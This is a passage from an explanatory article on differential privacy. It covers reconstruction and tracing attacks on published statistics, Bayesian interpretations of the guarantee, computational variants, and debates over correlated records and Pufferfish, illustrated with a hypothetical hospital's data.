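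Under these weaker assumptions, the chance differences grow like √d, so the attack needs more attributes, on the order of n², or about a million for 1,000 patients. The adversary can make the probability of wrongly flagging an outsider as small as they like, but the basic theorem guarantees only that the attack would correctly flag at least one person in the dataset. With more accurate averages and a larger reference group, the attack needs fewer attributes and flags more of the people in the dataset.

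The proof also assumes that a person's attributes are statistically independent and that the publisher doesn't already know the population averages, since a publisher who knew them could publish them and ignore the patients' data. Real genetic variants are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge, so the theorem does not give a success rate for any genetic study.

### How much noise tracing forces

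These results draw on fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers designed to catch people who leak digital copies. Each buyer gets a copy with a different pattern of hidden marks. Several buyers may combine their copies to disguise the source, but they can't spot a mark that all their copies share, so it remains in the combined copy. With a well-designed code, the seller can then identify at least one of those buyers.

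Mark Bun, Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan applied this to statistics in 2014. They treated the people in a dataset as the buyers and the published averages as the combined copy. If everyone in the dataset has a certain attribute, even a rough average must reflect it, just as a mark shared by all the buyers' copies survives in the combined copy. The seller's method for identifying a leaker therefore identifies someone in the dataset. No differentially private method can allow such an attack to succeed reliably, so the attack gives a lower bound on the noise these methods must add.

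The early proofs used an artificial distribution of attributes, which the adversary had to know very accurately. *Robust Traceability* allows a much wider range of distributions and reaches nearly the same bound. When ε and δ are small, a differentially private method can publish close to n² averages with reasonable accuracy, but not many more.

The amount of noise that stops tracing is thus nearly the amount that achieves differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues conclude that a publisher who already wants to prevent reconstruction and tracing loses no further accuracy by adopting differential privacy. This is a strong answer to the complaint that planning for an all-knowing adversary wastes accuracy, since an adversary who knows only two people's records already forces almost as much noise. But it applies only to releases with very many statistics. A hospital that publishes twenty averages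 releases far too few for these attacks to work, so this argument is no reason for it to add noise.

The attacks differ mainly in what they need from the publisher:

| Attack | What the adversary knows | Computing power | What the publisher must release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery algebra | Which businesses each total covers | Pen and paper | A few exact, overlapping totals |
| Trying every column | Who is in each subset | Unlimited | All 2^n counts, with errors below n/40 |
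| Linear program | Who is in each subset | An ordinary computer for moderate n | About n log² n random counts, with errors well below √n |
| Tracing with exact averages | The target's record and a large reference group | One sum per target | About n averages |
| Tracing with distorted averages | The target's record and one other person's | One sum per target | About n² averages |

None of these adversaries starts out knowing the secrets of everyone else in the data. But one who succeeds at reconstruction learns nearly all of them and can use them against the hospital's next release. Earlier publications alone can therefore produce someone close to the informed adversary.

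### Fewer and less convenient questions

One objection is that no hospital publishes counts for 100,000 random subsets of its patients, and this is partly right about the number of questions. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim note that heavy noise is unnecessary if the number of questions is small enough compared with the number of people, which they say becomes more realistic as databases grow. A health service that answers 5,000 questions about ten million patients faces little risk of wholesale reconstruction.

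But a large database does not protect a small group within it. *Exposed!* points out that an adversary can aim the attack at a subset, such as an extended family. For a ward of 30 patients, the attack with 2n questions needs only 60. The tolerated error is then less than half a person, so the answers would have to be exact. Even modest noise removes the attack's guarantee, but many published tables are exact.

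*The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks* (2012) proves that cross-tabulations can replace random subsets. Hospitals do publish such tables, for example the number of patients with diabetes by sex and smoking status. Roughly, the number of published figures must exceed the number of people by a constant factor. If the hospital cross-tabulates diabetes with every pair of yes-or-no attributes, 46 attributes give 1,035 pairs, more than its 1,000 patients. With every group of three, 20 attributes give 1,140 combinations. The attack again tolerates errors well below √n, and some entries can be completely wrong. Similar results hold for the coefficients of a logistic regression.

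This proof also idealises the data by treating the public attributes as random. In real data, attributes such as age and retirement are strongly correlated, so many of the 1,035 tables would repeat similar information. The theorem also leaves its constants unspecified, so a hospital can't use it to determine whether 46 attributes are safe and 60 are not.

Real tables also tend to put many people in the same category, so the adversary can't ask about each person separately and can recover at most the number of people with each combination of attributes. De proved that when there are fewer possible kinds of record than people, preventing the adversary from recovering these counts takes much more noise than preventing reconstruction in Dinur and Nissim's setting.

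The theorems show that a publisher can't rely on aggregation alone to protect privacy, but they don't show how vulnerable a particular set of tables is. Finding that out requires attacking the actual tables, as Census Bureau researchers later did with the published results of the 2010 census.

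## What differential privacy proves against an adversary who knows everyone else

The reconstruction and tracing theorems show how much noise a publisher needs to stop particular attacks. A general guarantee also has to cover attacks nobody has thought of, so it must state what an adversary should be unable to learn. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that couldn't be learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can guarantee this. Dwork had already published a version of the proof in the 2006 paper that named differential privacy, and the result motivated the definition.

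### A goal no useful release can meet

Dwork and Naor's example treats a person's exact height as a secret. An adversary has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Anyone who doesn't know that average learns little from the remark. But if a database gives the average as, say, 5 feet 6 inches, the adversary knows that Gross is 5 feet 4.

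Leaving Gross out of the database would not protect her, because the adversary doesn't need her record. Adding noise to the average would hardly help either. If the database covers 10,000 women whose heights all lie within a 40-inch range, replacing one woman changes the average by at most 0.004 inches. Laplace noise of about that size satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1, and the adversary still learns Gross's height almost exactly.

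To prove the general result, Dwork and Naor imagine a helper who knows the whole dataset and gives the adversary one extra fact. The helper might reveal that Farid has diabetes if and only if the hospital's total number of diabetes patients is even. An adversary with no idea of the total learns nothing about Farid's diagnosis from this, since odd and even are about equally likely. The helper has in effect encrypted the diagnosis, and the key is whether the total is odd or even. Once the hospital publishes a total of 130, anyone can compute the key, and the adversary learns that Farid has diabetes.

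If the release is noisy, the helper can't predict exactly which figures the adversary will see, so Dwork and Naor use a fuzzy extractor, a tool that produces the same key from any two sufficiently similar sets of answers. Their theorem requires that the answers be hard to guess in advance, that the data nearly always contain some secret, and that the release not already reveal it. Under these conditions, there is a fact that is useless alone but, combined with the release, exposes the secret with probability close to 1. Once the helper has found a secret, the attack takes little computation, so Dalenius's goal would be impossible to meet even against an adversary with an ordinary computer.

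Dwork and Naor concede that their adversary is "arguably contrived", but ordinary research violates the goal too. In an example from Kasiviswanathan and Smith's *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008), a health insurer learns from a clinical study that smoking is linked to lung disease and raises the premium of a smoker named Alice, whether or not she took part in the study. Preventing this would mean suppressing the study's main finding.

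Encryption achieves something close to Dalenius's goal because the intended reader has a key that an eavesdropper lacks. Published statistics have no such key, and their intended reader may also be the adversary.

### With and without one person's record

Dwork and Frank McSherry proposed a goal that publishers can meet: an adversary should reach nearly the same conclusions whether or not the release used a particular person's data. Ganta and colleagues announced a precise version in their paper on composition attacks, and Kasiviswanathan and Smith gave the full proofs.

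They describe the adversary's side information as a prior b, which gives a probability to every possible dataset. A prior can reflect anything the adversary knows or believes, including the records of 999 patients or a table from another hospital. After seeing an output t, the adversary uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior:

b₀(D | t) = Pr[M(D) = t] · b(D) / Σ_z Pr[M(z) = t] · b(z),

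where z runs over all possible datasets.

Now imagine that the hospital had replaced Farid's record with a fixed default entry before computing anything, and that the adversary knew this. Write D₋ᵢ for the dataset with person i's record replaced. The same output would then lead to a different posterior:

bᵢ(D | t) = Pr[M(D₋ᵢ) = t] · b(D) / Σ_z Pr[M(z₋ᵢ) = t] · b(z).

Kasiviswanathan and Smith measure the gap between these two posteriors by their total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any one statement about the data. They prove that under ε-differential privacy the gap is at most e^ε − 1 for every prior, output and person. At ε = 0.1 this is about 10.5 percentage points. If the real release leaves the adversary 60% sure that Farid has diabetes, the same output would have left them at least 49% sure without his record. In the smoking example, the insurer's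 opinion of Alice changes a great deal with or without her record, and the theorem limits only the difference between the two resulting opinions.

Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this bound is trivially true once ε exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The published proof supports only a weaker bound. In both the 2014 journal version and a later revision, the theorem assumes ε-differential privacy, but the proof starts from ε/2. Starting from ε, the same argument gives only e^(2ε) − 1, which is trivially true once ε exceeds about 0.35. *Relations Among Different Privacy Notions* (Zhao, 2019) restates the result with this weaker bound.

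A more direct calculation shows that the stated theorem is still correct. For each possible dataset, using Farid's real record instead of the default multiplies the probability of the output by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The odds of any statement therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which moves its probability by at most (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). This bound is smaller than e^ε − 1 and never reaches 1. It is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1 and 96 at ε = 4.

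When δ is above zero, some outputs may break the limit. Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that the guarantee remains meaningful if δ is smaller than about ε²/n. For 1,000 patients at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, their theorem limits the gap to about 35 percentage points, except with a probability of at most 0.4%. At δ = 10⁻⁶, that probability could be almost 13%. The true figures may be much lower than these upper limits, but the limits are another reason to choose a very small δ.

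The probability of an exception also depends on the real data being the kind the adversary expects. Kasiviswanathan and Smith report a counterexample by Dwork and McSherry, which can be adapted to the hospital. Suppose an adversary is wrongly certain that no patient other than Farid has diabetes, and gives him a 50% chance of having it. The hospital publishes its count of 130 with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 5, which satisfies the definition at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. A published figure near 130 would be very unlikely if the true count were one, but far less likely still if it were zero, so the adversary becomes more than 99% sure that Farid has diabetes. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, they could be at most 73% sure. The adversary would have drawn the same conclusion if Farid were healthy, so his own record did not cause it.

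The informed adversary matters because of a converse theorem. Suppose an adversary knows the other 999 records and considers two possible values of Farid's equally likely. If the hospital replaced his record, no output could change those odds. If no output of the real release can change the adversary's probability for either value by more than 5 percentage points, then no output can be more than 0.55/0.45 times as likely under one value as under the other, so ε is at most about 0.2. Zhao gives the general formula. A publisher who wants to limit the difference between what an adversary believes after the real release and after one with the record replaced, for every possible prior, therefore has to satisfy differential privacy, because the informed adversary holds one of those priors.

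### A limit on the odds

For the informed adversary, a simpler limit compares beliefs before and after the release. Kasiviswanathan and Smith say that the original paper by Dwork, McSherry and colleagues used this comparison only for informed adversaries.

This adversary has only two datasets left to choose between, D_yes and D_no, which differ in Farid's diagnosis. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

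odds after the release = odds before × Pr[M(D_yes) = t] / Pr[M(D_no) = t].

The two datasets are neighbours, so with δ = 0 the last fraction lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and the release can multiply or divide the adversary's odds by at most e^ε. The table shows how far this could raise the probability that Farid has diabetes, from three starting probabilities. The middle one is the diabetes rate among all the hospital's patients.

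| ε | Largest factor | From 1% to at most | From 13% to at most | From 50% to at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 14.2% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 28.9% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 35.5% | 89.1% | 98.2% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.97% | 99.995% |

The limit works in the other direction too. At ε = 1, a probability of 50% can't fall below 27%.

No general proof could lower these limits, because some methods that satisfy the definition reach them. If the hospital published Farid's true diagnosis with probability 73.1% and the opposite diagnosis otherwise, it would satisfy the definition at ε = 1, and the adversary's accuracy would be exactly at the limit. The noisy count comes close, letting the informed adversary guess correctly about 70% of the time.

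At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an adversary to become almost certain of something they had thought very unlikely. An actual release may reveal far less, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. Separate bounds apply when an adversary has several targets at once or doesn't know everyone else's data.

The table uses the replacement convention. Under the add-or-remove convention, the factor can be as large as e^(2ε), so at ε = 1 a probability of 50% could rise to 88%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) interprets several other versions of the definition to explain how the US Census Bureau protected its 2020 redistricting data.

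### Why the limit is a ratio

The definition limits the ratio between two probabilities. Limiting their difference instead might seem simpler. The hospital would then have to keep the replacement of Farid's record from changing the probability of any set of outputs by more than a small amount, which is a limit on total variation distance.

Kasiviswanathan and Smith show that this rule fails badly. Their counterexample is a method that picks one person at random and publishes that person's full record, which exposes somebody every time. Replacing Farid's record makes a difference only if the hospital picks him. With 1,000 patients, no probability changes by more than 0.001, so the method passes the test at that level.

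A stricter limit would rule out this method, but also useful statistics. The hospital could turn its dataset into any other dataset of the same size by replacing its patients one at a time. If each replacement changed the probabilities by at most one in a million, all 1,000 replacements together would change them by at most one in a thousand, so the hospital would publish nearly the same thing whatever illnesses its patients had.

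Ratios avoid this problem because they multiply. At ε = 0.1, a thousand replacements allow a factor of e^100, so very different datasets can still produce very different results. The random-record method also fails the ratio test, because it publishes "Farid, diabetes" with probability 0.001 if he has diabetes and probability 0 if he doesn't, which no finite ε allows. A δ of 0.001 would allow it, much like the lottery that Dwork and colleagues reject.

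Statistical tests can make the random-record method look safe. Assuming that people's records are independent, Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou interpreted differential privacy as a limit on how well an adversary can test a claim about one person. If a test for diabetes wrongly flags a healthy Farid 5% of the time, then at ε = 1 it can correctly flag a diabetic Farid at most 13.6% of the time. For the random-record method the limit is 5.1%, which looks better. It is low because the hospital will probably pick someone else and publish that person's full record.

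### Unlimited computing power

Differential privacy's guarantee holds however much computing power the adversary has. Whatever calculation the adversary runs on the published output, some set of outputs leads to the conclusion "Farid has diabetes", and the definition limits how much Farid's record can change the probability of any set of outputs. A faster computer can help the adversary work out which outputs point to diabetes, but it can't change how often the hospital produces them. For the same reason, no post-processing of the output can weaken the guarantee.

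An encrypted table is different because it contains every record, and only the difficulty of breaking the encryption keeps the records secret. Someone may be able to read them decades later.

Software often falls short of the full guarantee because it takes its noise from a pseudo-random generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. An adversary with unlimited computing power and enough published figures could try every seed, find the one that fits and subtract the noise. *Computational Differential Privacy* (Mironov, Pandey and colleagues, 2009) therefore defines weaker guarantees that hold only against adversaries with realistic computing power.

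One version keeps the usual inequality but applies it only to adversaries that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of a security parameter such as the length of the seed. It also allows a small extra probability that shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of that parameter. Another version requires the release to be indistinguishable to these adversaries from the output of a method that satisfies the ordinary definition.

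Mironov and colleagues show that without the small extra probability, the first version would be equivalent to ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. Checking whether an output equals one particular value is quick, so the inequality would have to hold for each value. Adding up the inequalities for the values in any set would then extend it to that set.

Limiting the adversary's computing power helps most when the data are split between organisations that don't trust each other. Suppose two hospitals hold yes-or-no lists for the same people and want to know how many entries differ. Cryptography lets them calculate the answer as if a trusted third party held both lists and added noise once, so the error doesn't grow with the length of the lists. Against an unlimited adversary, the best protocol from Mironov and colleagues had an error proportional to the answer. Two of them, Omer Reingold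 and Salil Vadhan, later proved that a gap in accuracy between the two cases is unavoidable.

A single publisher who holds all the data gains much less from assuming that the adversary has limited computing power. Groce, Katz and Yerukhimovich proved this for releases that consist of a fixed number of numerical answers, in *Limits of Computational Differential Privacy in the Client/Server Setting*. For common measures of error, adding a tiny amount of further noise turns any method with this weaker guarantee into one that has the ordinary guarantee and is almost as fast and accurate. A hospital that publishes a few counts can therefore protect against an adversary with unlimited computing power and lose almost no speed or accuracy.

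Their proof does not cover trained classifiers, synthetic datasets or very long lists of answers. In *Towards Separating Computational and Statistical Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Ilango and colleagues (2023) found the first task that, under some strong cryptographic assumptions, a single publisher can perform only with the weaker guarantee. Roughly, the publisher releases a scrambled program that accepts the true dataset and rejects any that differs from it in too many places. An adversary with unlimited time could try every possible dataset until the program accepted one, and recover most of the data. A realistic adversary cannot test enough datasets to learn much about any one person. Ghazi and colleagues designed this task for the proof and leave open whether any natural task offers a similar gain.

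### The case for planning for the worst

The best argument for allowing any amount of side information is that a publisher can't foresee what will become available or withdraw a release once it does. In Wen and Li's test, the share of interviewees whom a language model could identify more than doubled in fifteen months, although the interviews had not changed. The Bayesian theorem holds for every prior, including one that reflects information the adversary obtains years later.

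Covering every prior can require a lot of noise, though, because some priors are wildly implausible. Suppose a hospital with 1,001 patients publishes their median age. Replacing one patient would normally move the median by a few weeks at most. But if 501 patients were newborns and 500 were aged 100, replacing one newborn with a centenarian would move it by 100 years. Laplace noise scaled to a change that large would make the published median useless.

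Kasiviswanathan and Smith prove that a publisher can scale the noise to ordinary datasets and still protect people against any adversary who assigns the unusual datasets a combined probability far below 1/n. The guarantee does not cover other adversaries. This seems a reasonable compromise for a median age, but it requires the publisher to judge what adversaries might believe, which was the weakness of k-anonymity.

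Ganta and colleagues point out that as more organisations release data about a person, it becomes harder to keep track of them all, which is another reason to assume the worst about what an adversary knows. A guarantee that holds whatever others publish lets each organisation design its release alone. In their example of Alice's employer, the second hospital's table raised the employer's probability that she had AIDS from 25% to 100%. Had that hospital instead published its statistics at ε = 0.1, the probability could have risen to at most 27%, provided the employer saw no connection between Alice's illness and other patients' records.

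Epsilons add up even when organisations design their releases separately. If ten organisations each use ε = 1 to release statistics about the same person, an adversary who combines the releases can become nearly certain about that person's data.

Defenders of the definition also argue that protection against the strongest adversary covers all weaker ones. This is true of the comparison with and without Farid's record, whatever the adversary's prior, but not of the comparison before and after the release. An adversary who already knows the height of every woman in the database can calculate the average, so publishing it reveals nothing new about Terry Gross, but someone who has only heard the remark about her learns her height.

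The odds in the table therefore limit everything an informed adversary can learn from the release. A less informed adversary may learn much more, but differential privacy limits only the part that depends on the target's own record. *On the Semantics of Differential Privacy and Its Responsible Use* (2025) reports that data scientists still don't broadly understand what the guarantee means, especially when people's records are correlated, a case researchers have long disagreed about.

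## Theoretical objections: correlated records and facts about groups

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala began the argument over correlated records with *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). They accepted the mathematics of differential privacy but disputed three popular interpretations of it: that it assumes nothing about how the data arose, that it protects a person even if an attacker knows about everyone else in the data, and that it withstands any background knowledge. Researchers still make the objection. For example, *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) cites the 2011 paper for the point that the guarantee can protect people less than advertised.

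### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem applies to any useful release, whether or not it is differentially private. If a secret has k possible values and a release is accurate enough to almost always tell k datasets apart, then there is a possible data-generating process under which all k values are equally likely before the release, but the adversary can almost always identify the right one after seeing it.

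The hospital's noisy diabetes count illustrates this for k = 2. At ε = 0.1 the average error is 10, so a true count of 0 is easy to tell from a true count of 1,000. Suppose an adversary knows that either all 1,000 patients have diabetes or none do, with equal probability. The adversary gives Farid a 50% chance of having diabetes before the release and is practically certain whether he has it afterwards.

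Diabetes doesn't behave like that, but Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that the hospital has to assume it doesn't. A publisher who claims that a useful release reveals little about Farid must rule out some ways the data could have arisen. The alternative, which they call free-lunch privacy, requires nearly the same output distribution on every pair of datasets, including pairs that are not neighbours. A hospital that met this requirement at a small ε could publish almost nothing useful.

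### Ten relatives and one count

A more realistic case, adapted from the same paper, involves Bob and nine relatives who live at one address. They have been exposed to a disease so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. The hospital publishes the number of infected patients at the address, with Laplace noise at ε = 1.

The true count is 0 or 10. An adversary who starts from even odds guesses "infected" if the published figure is above 5 and "not infected" otherwise. The guess is wrong only if the noise exceeds 5 in the wrong direction, which happens with probability ½e^(−5), or about 0.3%. The adversary is therefore right about Bob 99.7% of the time, whereas an informed adversary at ε = 1 can be right at most 73% of the time.

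Differential privacy does limit what the count reveals about the whole family, through a property called group privacy. As with the patient's twelve visits, the e^ε factors multiply, so the guarantee for the ten relatives as a group is 10ε. At ε = 1, the release can change the odds by a factor of up to e^10.

| ε for one record | ε for the ten relatives | Highest accuracy the group bound allows | Accuracy with Laplace noise |
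|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.3% | 95.9% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% | 69.7% |

The group bound is not very pessimistic here, because at ε = 1 the published figure is at least 10 or at most 0 about half the time, and any such figure changes the odds by the full factor of e^10. To give the family the protection that one person has at ε = 1, the hospital would have to use ε = 0.1, which would raise the average error to 10, the size of the family.

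### When an adversary who knows less learns more

An informed adversary who already knows that Bob's nine relatives are infected can tell that Bob is infected too, and so learns nothing more about him from the count. Someone who knows only that Bob and his relatives share the same status learns far more from it.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage*, worked out milder cases with two yes-or-no records. The publisher releases their sum with Laplace noise at ε = 1, and the adversary wants to know the first record. An informed adversary also knows the second record, while a less informed one knows only how often the two match. Converted from their logarithmic measure, the largest factors by which the release can change the odds are:

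| How often the two records match | Informed adversary | Adversary who knows neither record |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.7 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% (independent) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 98% | 2.7 | 7.1 |

When the records tend to match, the second record pushes the sum in the same direction as the first, so the less informed adversary sees a stronger signal. When they tend to differ, their effects on the sum partly cancel, so the more informed adversary has the advantage. With many negatively correlated records, no simple rule determines which adversary learns more.

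Li and colleagues also prove that when the records are independent, the limit of e^ε holds no matter how many of the other records the adversary knows. Critics have this in mind when they say that differential privacy assumes either independent records or an informed adversary.

### Friends of friends and earlier totals

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's other examples concern traces that a person leaves outside their own record. Suppose Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice to Charlie, and the two become linked. One version of differential privacy for networks hides any single link, and a stronger version hides a person together with all their links. Neither treats the link between Alice and Charlie as Bob's, although it exists because he joined. In a growing network, one early link can lead to many others, so statistics about the later network may contain a lot of evidence that Bob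 took part.

In the last example, suppose the hospital has already published exact diabetes totals for streets 1 and 2 together, streets 2 and 3 together, and so on up to street 200. These are 199 totals for 200 unknown counts, so they do not determine any street's count by themselves. Later the hospital publishes a separate count for each street, adding Laplace noise with an average error of 1. Each patient lives on only one street, so the whole list has ε = 1.

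With the exact totals, anyone who knew the count for one street could calculate the counts for all the others, so each noisy count gives an independent estimate of the count for street 1. The average of these 200 estimates has a standard deviation of 0.1, so rounding it gives the exact count more than 99.999% of the time. The adversary can then calculate the other 199 counts. If Farid is the only patient on his street, the adversary learns his diagnosis.

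The second release still meets its guarantee. Had the hospital left Farid out of the noisy counts, the average would have moved by 0.005 and the adversary would have reached the same answer. The weakness is in the earlier release, which used his record without noise. Kifer and Machanavajjhala propose redefining neighbouring datasets so that both must match the totals already published. In this example, changing one street's count by one would then require changing all 200, so the noise would have to be about 200 times larger.

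### What one person's record causes

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019) give the main reply to these examples in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*. They argue that the guarantee concerns the effect of using one person's data, so it needs no assumption about how people's data are related.

Their example is a survey about a genetic disease, in which Ada and her son Byron both take part. Learning that Ada's form says "positive" also tells us something about Byron's form, because he may have inherited the disease. Overwriting the entry on Ada's form tells us nothing about Byron and leaves his form as it was. Tschantz and colleagues write this kind of intervention as do(Dᵢ = d), where Dᵢ is the data point that person i hands over. They prove that ε-differential privacy is equivalent to requiring, for every population, every person i, every output o and any two values d and d′, that

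Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(Dᵢ = d′)].

If we replace the intervention with ordinary conditioning, or learning that Dᵢ = d, the requirement becomes strictly stronger. Differential privacy implies this stronger requirement only if people's data points are independent.

Changing a person's data can have a smaller effect than changing the facts behind it. Changing only Ada's form affects the survey's result by at most ε. If someone could change her genes, Byron's form might change too, so the effect could be as large as 2ε. Tschantz and colleagues connect this to Frank McSherry's distinction between secrets *from* you, which you hand over, and secrets *about* you, which other people's data may also reveal.

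Suppose the hospital replaces Bob's record with one that shows no infection. The true count is then 0 or 9, and the adversary is right 99.4% of the time instead of 99.7%. Bob's own record makes almost no difference, which is all that differential privacy guarantees, but this also means he can't protect himself by withholding it.

This dispute is partly about words. Both sides accept the same theorems, and whether differential privacy "assumes independence" depends on which guarantee is meant. It needs that assumption to limit what the adversary can learn about Ada, but not to limit how much her form adds to what the adversary learns.

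They also disagree about what a publisher owes people. On the causal reading, a breach occurs only if a person's own record causes the inference. In their 2011 paper, Kifer and Machanavajjhala instead ask whether an attacker can find evidence anywhere in the data that the person took part. Tschantz and colleagues accept that hiding such evidence can be a reasonable goal. For the social network, they suggest modeling how it grows causally and limiting the total effect of Bob's joining, though they admit that such models are hard to get right.

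The two critics, Kifer and Machanavajjhala, have moved towards the causal reading. In 2022, they and their colleagues wrote that an unwanted inference is a privacy breach only if including the person's information caused it. But *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), which Kifer co-wrote, maintains that comparing results with and without a person's record may mean little when data are correlated. If one patient may have infected others, the others' records still hold strong clues about that patient after the patient's own record is deleted. Removing every trace of the patient might require emptying the dataset, and a release that looked much the same with an empty dataset would be useless.

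The objection is strongest for small, identifiable groups. Deleting all ten records at Bob's address would remove the evidence about him, so the hospital can protect him by making the household its privacy unit. This does not work if an infection could have spread to anyone.

### Facts about a whole population

Some inferences would hold whichever household was removed from the data, such as the insurer's conclusion that a smoker is at risk of lung disease. The first Cancer Prevention Study, a large American study that linked smoking to cancer, ended in 1972. Kifer and colleagues point out that it therefore could not have used data from any smoker born later.

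Cormode (2018), in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy*, showed how easily such inferences can become predictions about individuals. The attack builds a naive Bayes classifier, which predicts a private attribute from several others that an observer might know. To predict occupation, for example, the adversary needs to know how many people have each occupation, and how many within each occupation have a given sex, level of education and so on. From these counts the classifier picks the occupation s that maximises

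Pr[s] · Pr[t₁ | s] · … · Pr[t_m | s],

where t₁ to t_m are the target's known attributes. Cormode added differentially private noise to the counts before building the classifier. Each person affects only about m of them, so for the usual values of ε the noise is in the single or double digits. That hides any one person but barely changes counts drawn from tens of thousands of people.

Always guessing the most common occupation would be right for 13% of the 30,718 people from the Adult census data, and always guessing the most common marital status would be right for 45%. The classifier beat both baselines. Its accuracy fell only gradually as the noise increased, and remained non-trivial even at ε = 0.01. The classifier was more than 80% confident about marital status for roughly a quarter of the people and about occupation for 1%. In some of Cormode's tests, these confident predictions were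 right 85% of the time.

The classifier was about as accurate for people whose data Cormode had held back as for people whose data went into the counts. This is strong evidence that the predictions came from general patterns, which differential privacy allows a release to reveal. Cormode still calls the method an attack, because the adversary could not have made these inferences without the release and has no reason to care whether the victim took part. An insurer, for example, could use a large genetic study to obtain a classifier that it would never have paid to build.

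Cormode also compared this with an earlier attack by Kifer on l-diverse tables, which some researchers had treated as decisive against such methods. With groups of seven, Kifer's attack predicted occupation correctly less than 30% of the time, worse than the classifier built from differentially private counts. Cormode concludes that anyone who rejects l-diversity because of that attack would have to reject differential privacy too. That conclusion holds for predictions from population patterns, but l-diversity has other weaknesses, including the intersection attack on Alice's two hospital tables.

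Tschantz and colleagues also discuss a study that trained a neural network to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Training it with differential privacy would assure each participant that their photograph had little effect on the model. Staying out of the study would therefore do little to help someone who feared the finished model, and they would have to persuade others to stay out too. For this reason, Tschantz and colleagues consider the causal reading useful for one person deciding whether to take part, and limits on inference useful for the participants as a group.

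### Definitions that name the adversary's beliefs

The simplest way for publishers to limit inference despite correlations is to treat each correlated group as one record, but *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) warns that the noise becomes unmanageable as groups grow. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy*, describe a finer method that weights each related record by a coefficient between 0 and 1. If Bob's nine relatives each had a coefficient of 0.2, the hospital would scale its noise by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 instead of 10. This method depends on how well the publisher can estimate the coefficients.

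Kifer and Machanavajjhala's own proposal, Pufferfish, makes the assumptions explicit. The publisher lists pairs of statements that an adversary should not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob is infected" and "Bob is not infected". The publisher also chooses a set of priors that an adversary might hold. For every listed pair s and s′, every prior θ under which both are possible, and every output t, the release must satisfy

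Pr[M(Data) = t | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(Data) = t | s′, θ].

These probabilities depend on both the noise and the adversary's uncertainty about the data. For an adversary with one of the chosen priors, the output therefore changes the odds between the two statements by a factor of at most e^ε, even if that prior includes the link between Bob and his relatives. If the chosen priors are exactly those under which people's records are independent, Pufferfish is equivalent to ordinary differential privacy.

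However, Pufferfish does not guarantee composition. Bai and colleagues show this with an extreme example, adapted here to Farid. The hospital publishes two complete datasets side by side. In the left one Farid has diabetes, and in the right one he doesn't. One is the real dataset, and the hospital draws the other at random from the adversary's prior. A single release reveals nothing about which is real, so ε is zero for this one secret. If the hospital repeats the release with a new fake, the adversary can identify the real dataset because it stays the same.

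Protecting more secrets doesn't necessarily prevent this. In another example from Bai and colleagues, every entry in a yes-or-no dataset is a protected secret and a single release leaks nothing about any of them, yet it takes only three releases on average to reveal the whole dataset. They then prove that Pufferfish methods whose epsilons add up across releases must satisfy further inequalities. If the methods must also withstand post-processing, those inequalities have the same form as those in differential privacy.

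They therefore recommend starting from a differentially private method and adjusting its ε. If b entries are closely tied to a secret, and the rest of the data could by itself change the odds by a factor of at most e^a, then a method that protects each entry at ε gives a Pufferfish guarantee of bε + a.

Suppose Bob's household accounts for ten entries and everyone else's infections could change the odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.6. For a Pufferfish guarantee of 1, the hospital needs ε = (1 − 0.5)/10 = 0.05, which gives a count an average error of 20. Treating all 1,000 patients as one group would require ε = 0.001 and an average error of 1,000. The extra 0.5 counts only once, so ten such releases have a total of 10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5 instead of 10.

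These quantities can be hard to calculate. *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) reports that calibrating Pufferfish is NP-hard (no fast general method is known) and that this has confined implementations to "toy-size releases". Bai and colleagues need only an upper limit on a, which is easier to find for simple structures such as chains in which each entry depends on the one before.

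*Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) bases its guarantee on the true distribution of the data instead of each adversary's beliefs. The guarantee limits how much a release can raise the chance of guessing any feature of the data, whatever side information the adversary has. At a leakage of 5, that chance can rise by a factor of at most e^5, or about 148, so a feature that people could guess one time in a million stays below one in 6,700. But a yes-or-no diagnosis with even odds needs only a factor of 2 to become certain, so the guarantee helps Farid only if the leakage is below about 0.69.

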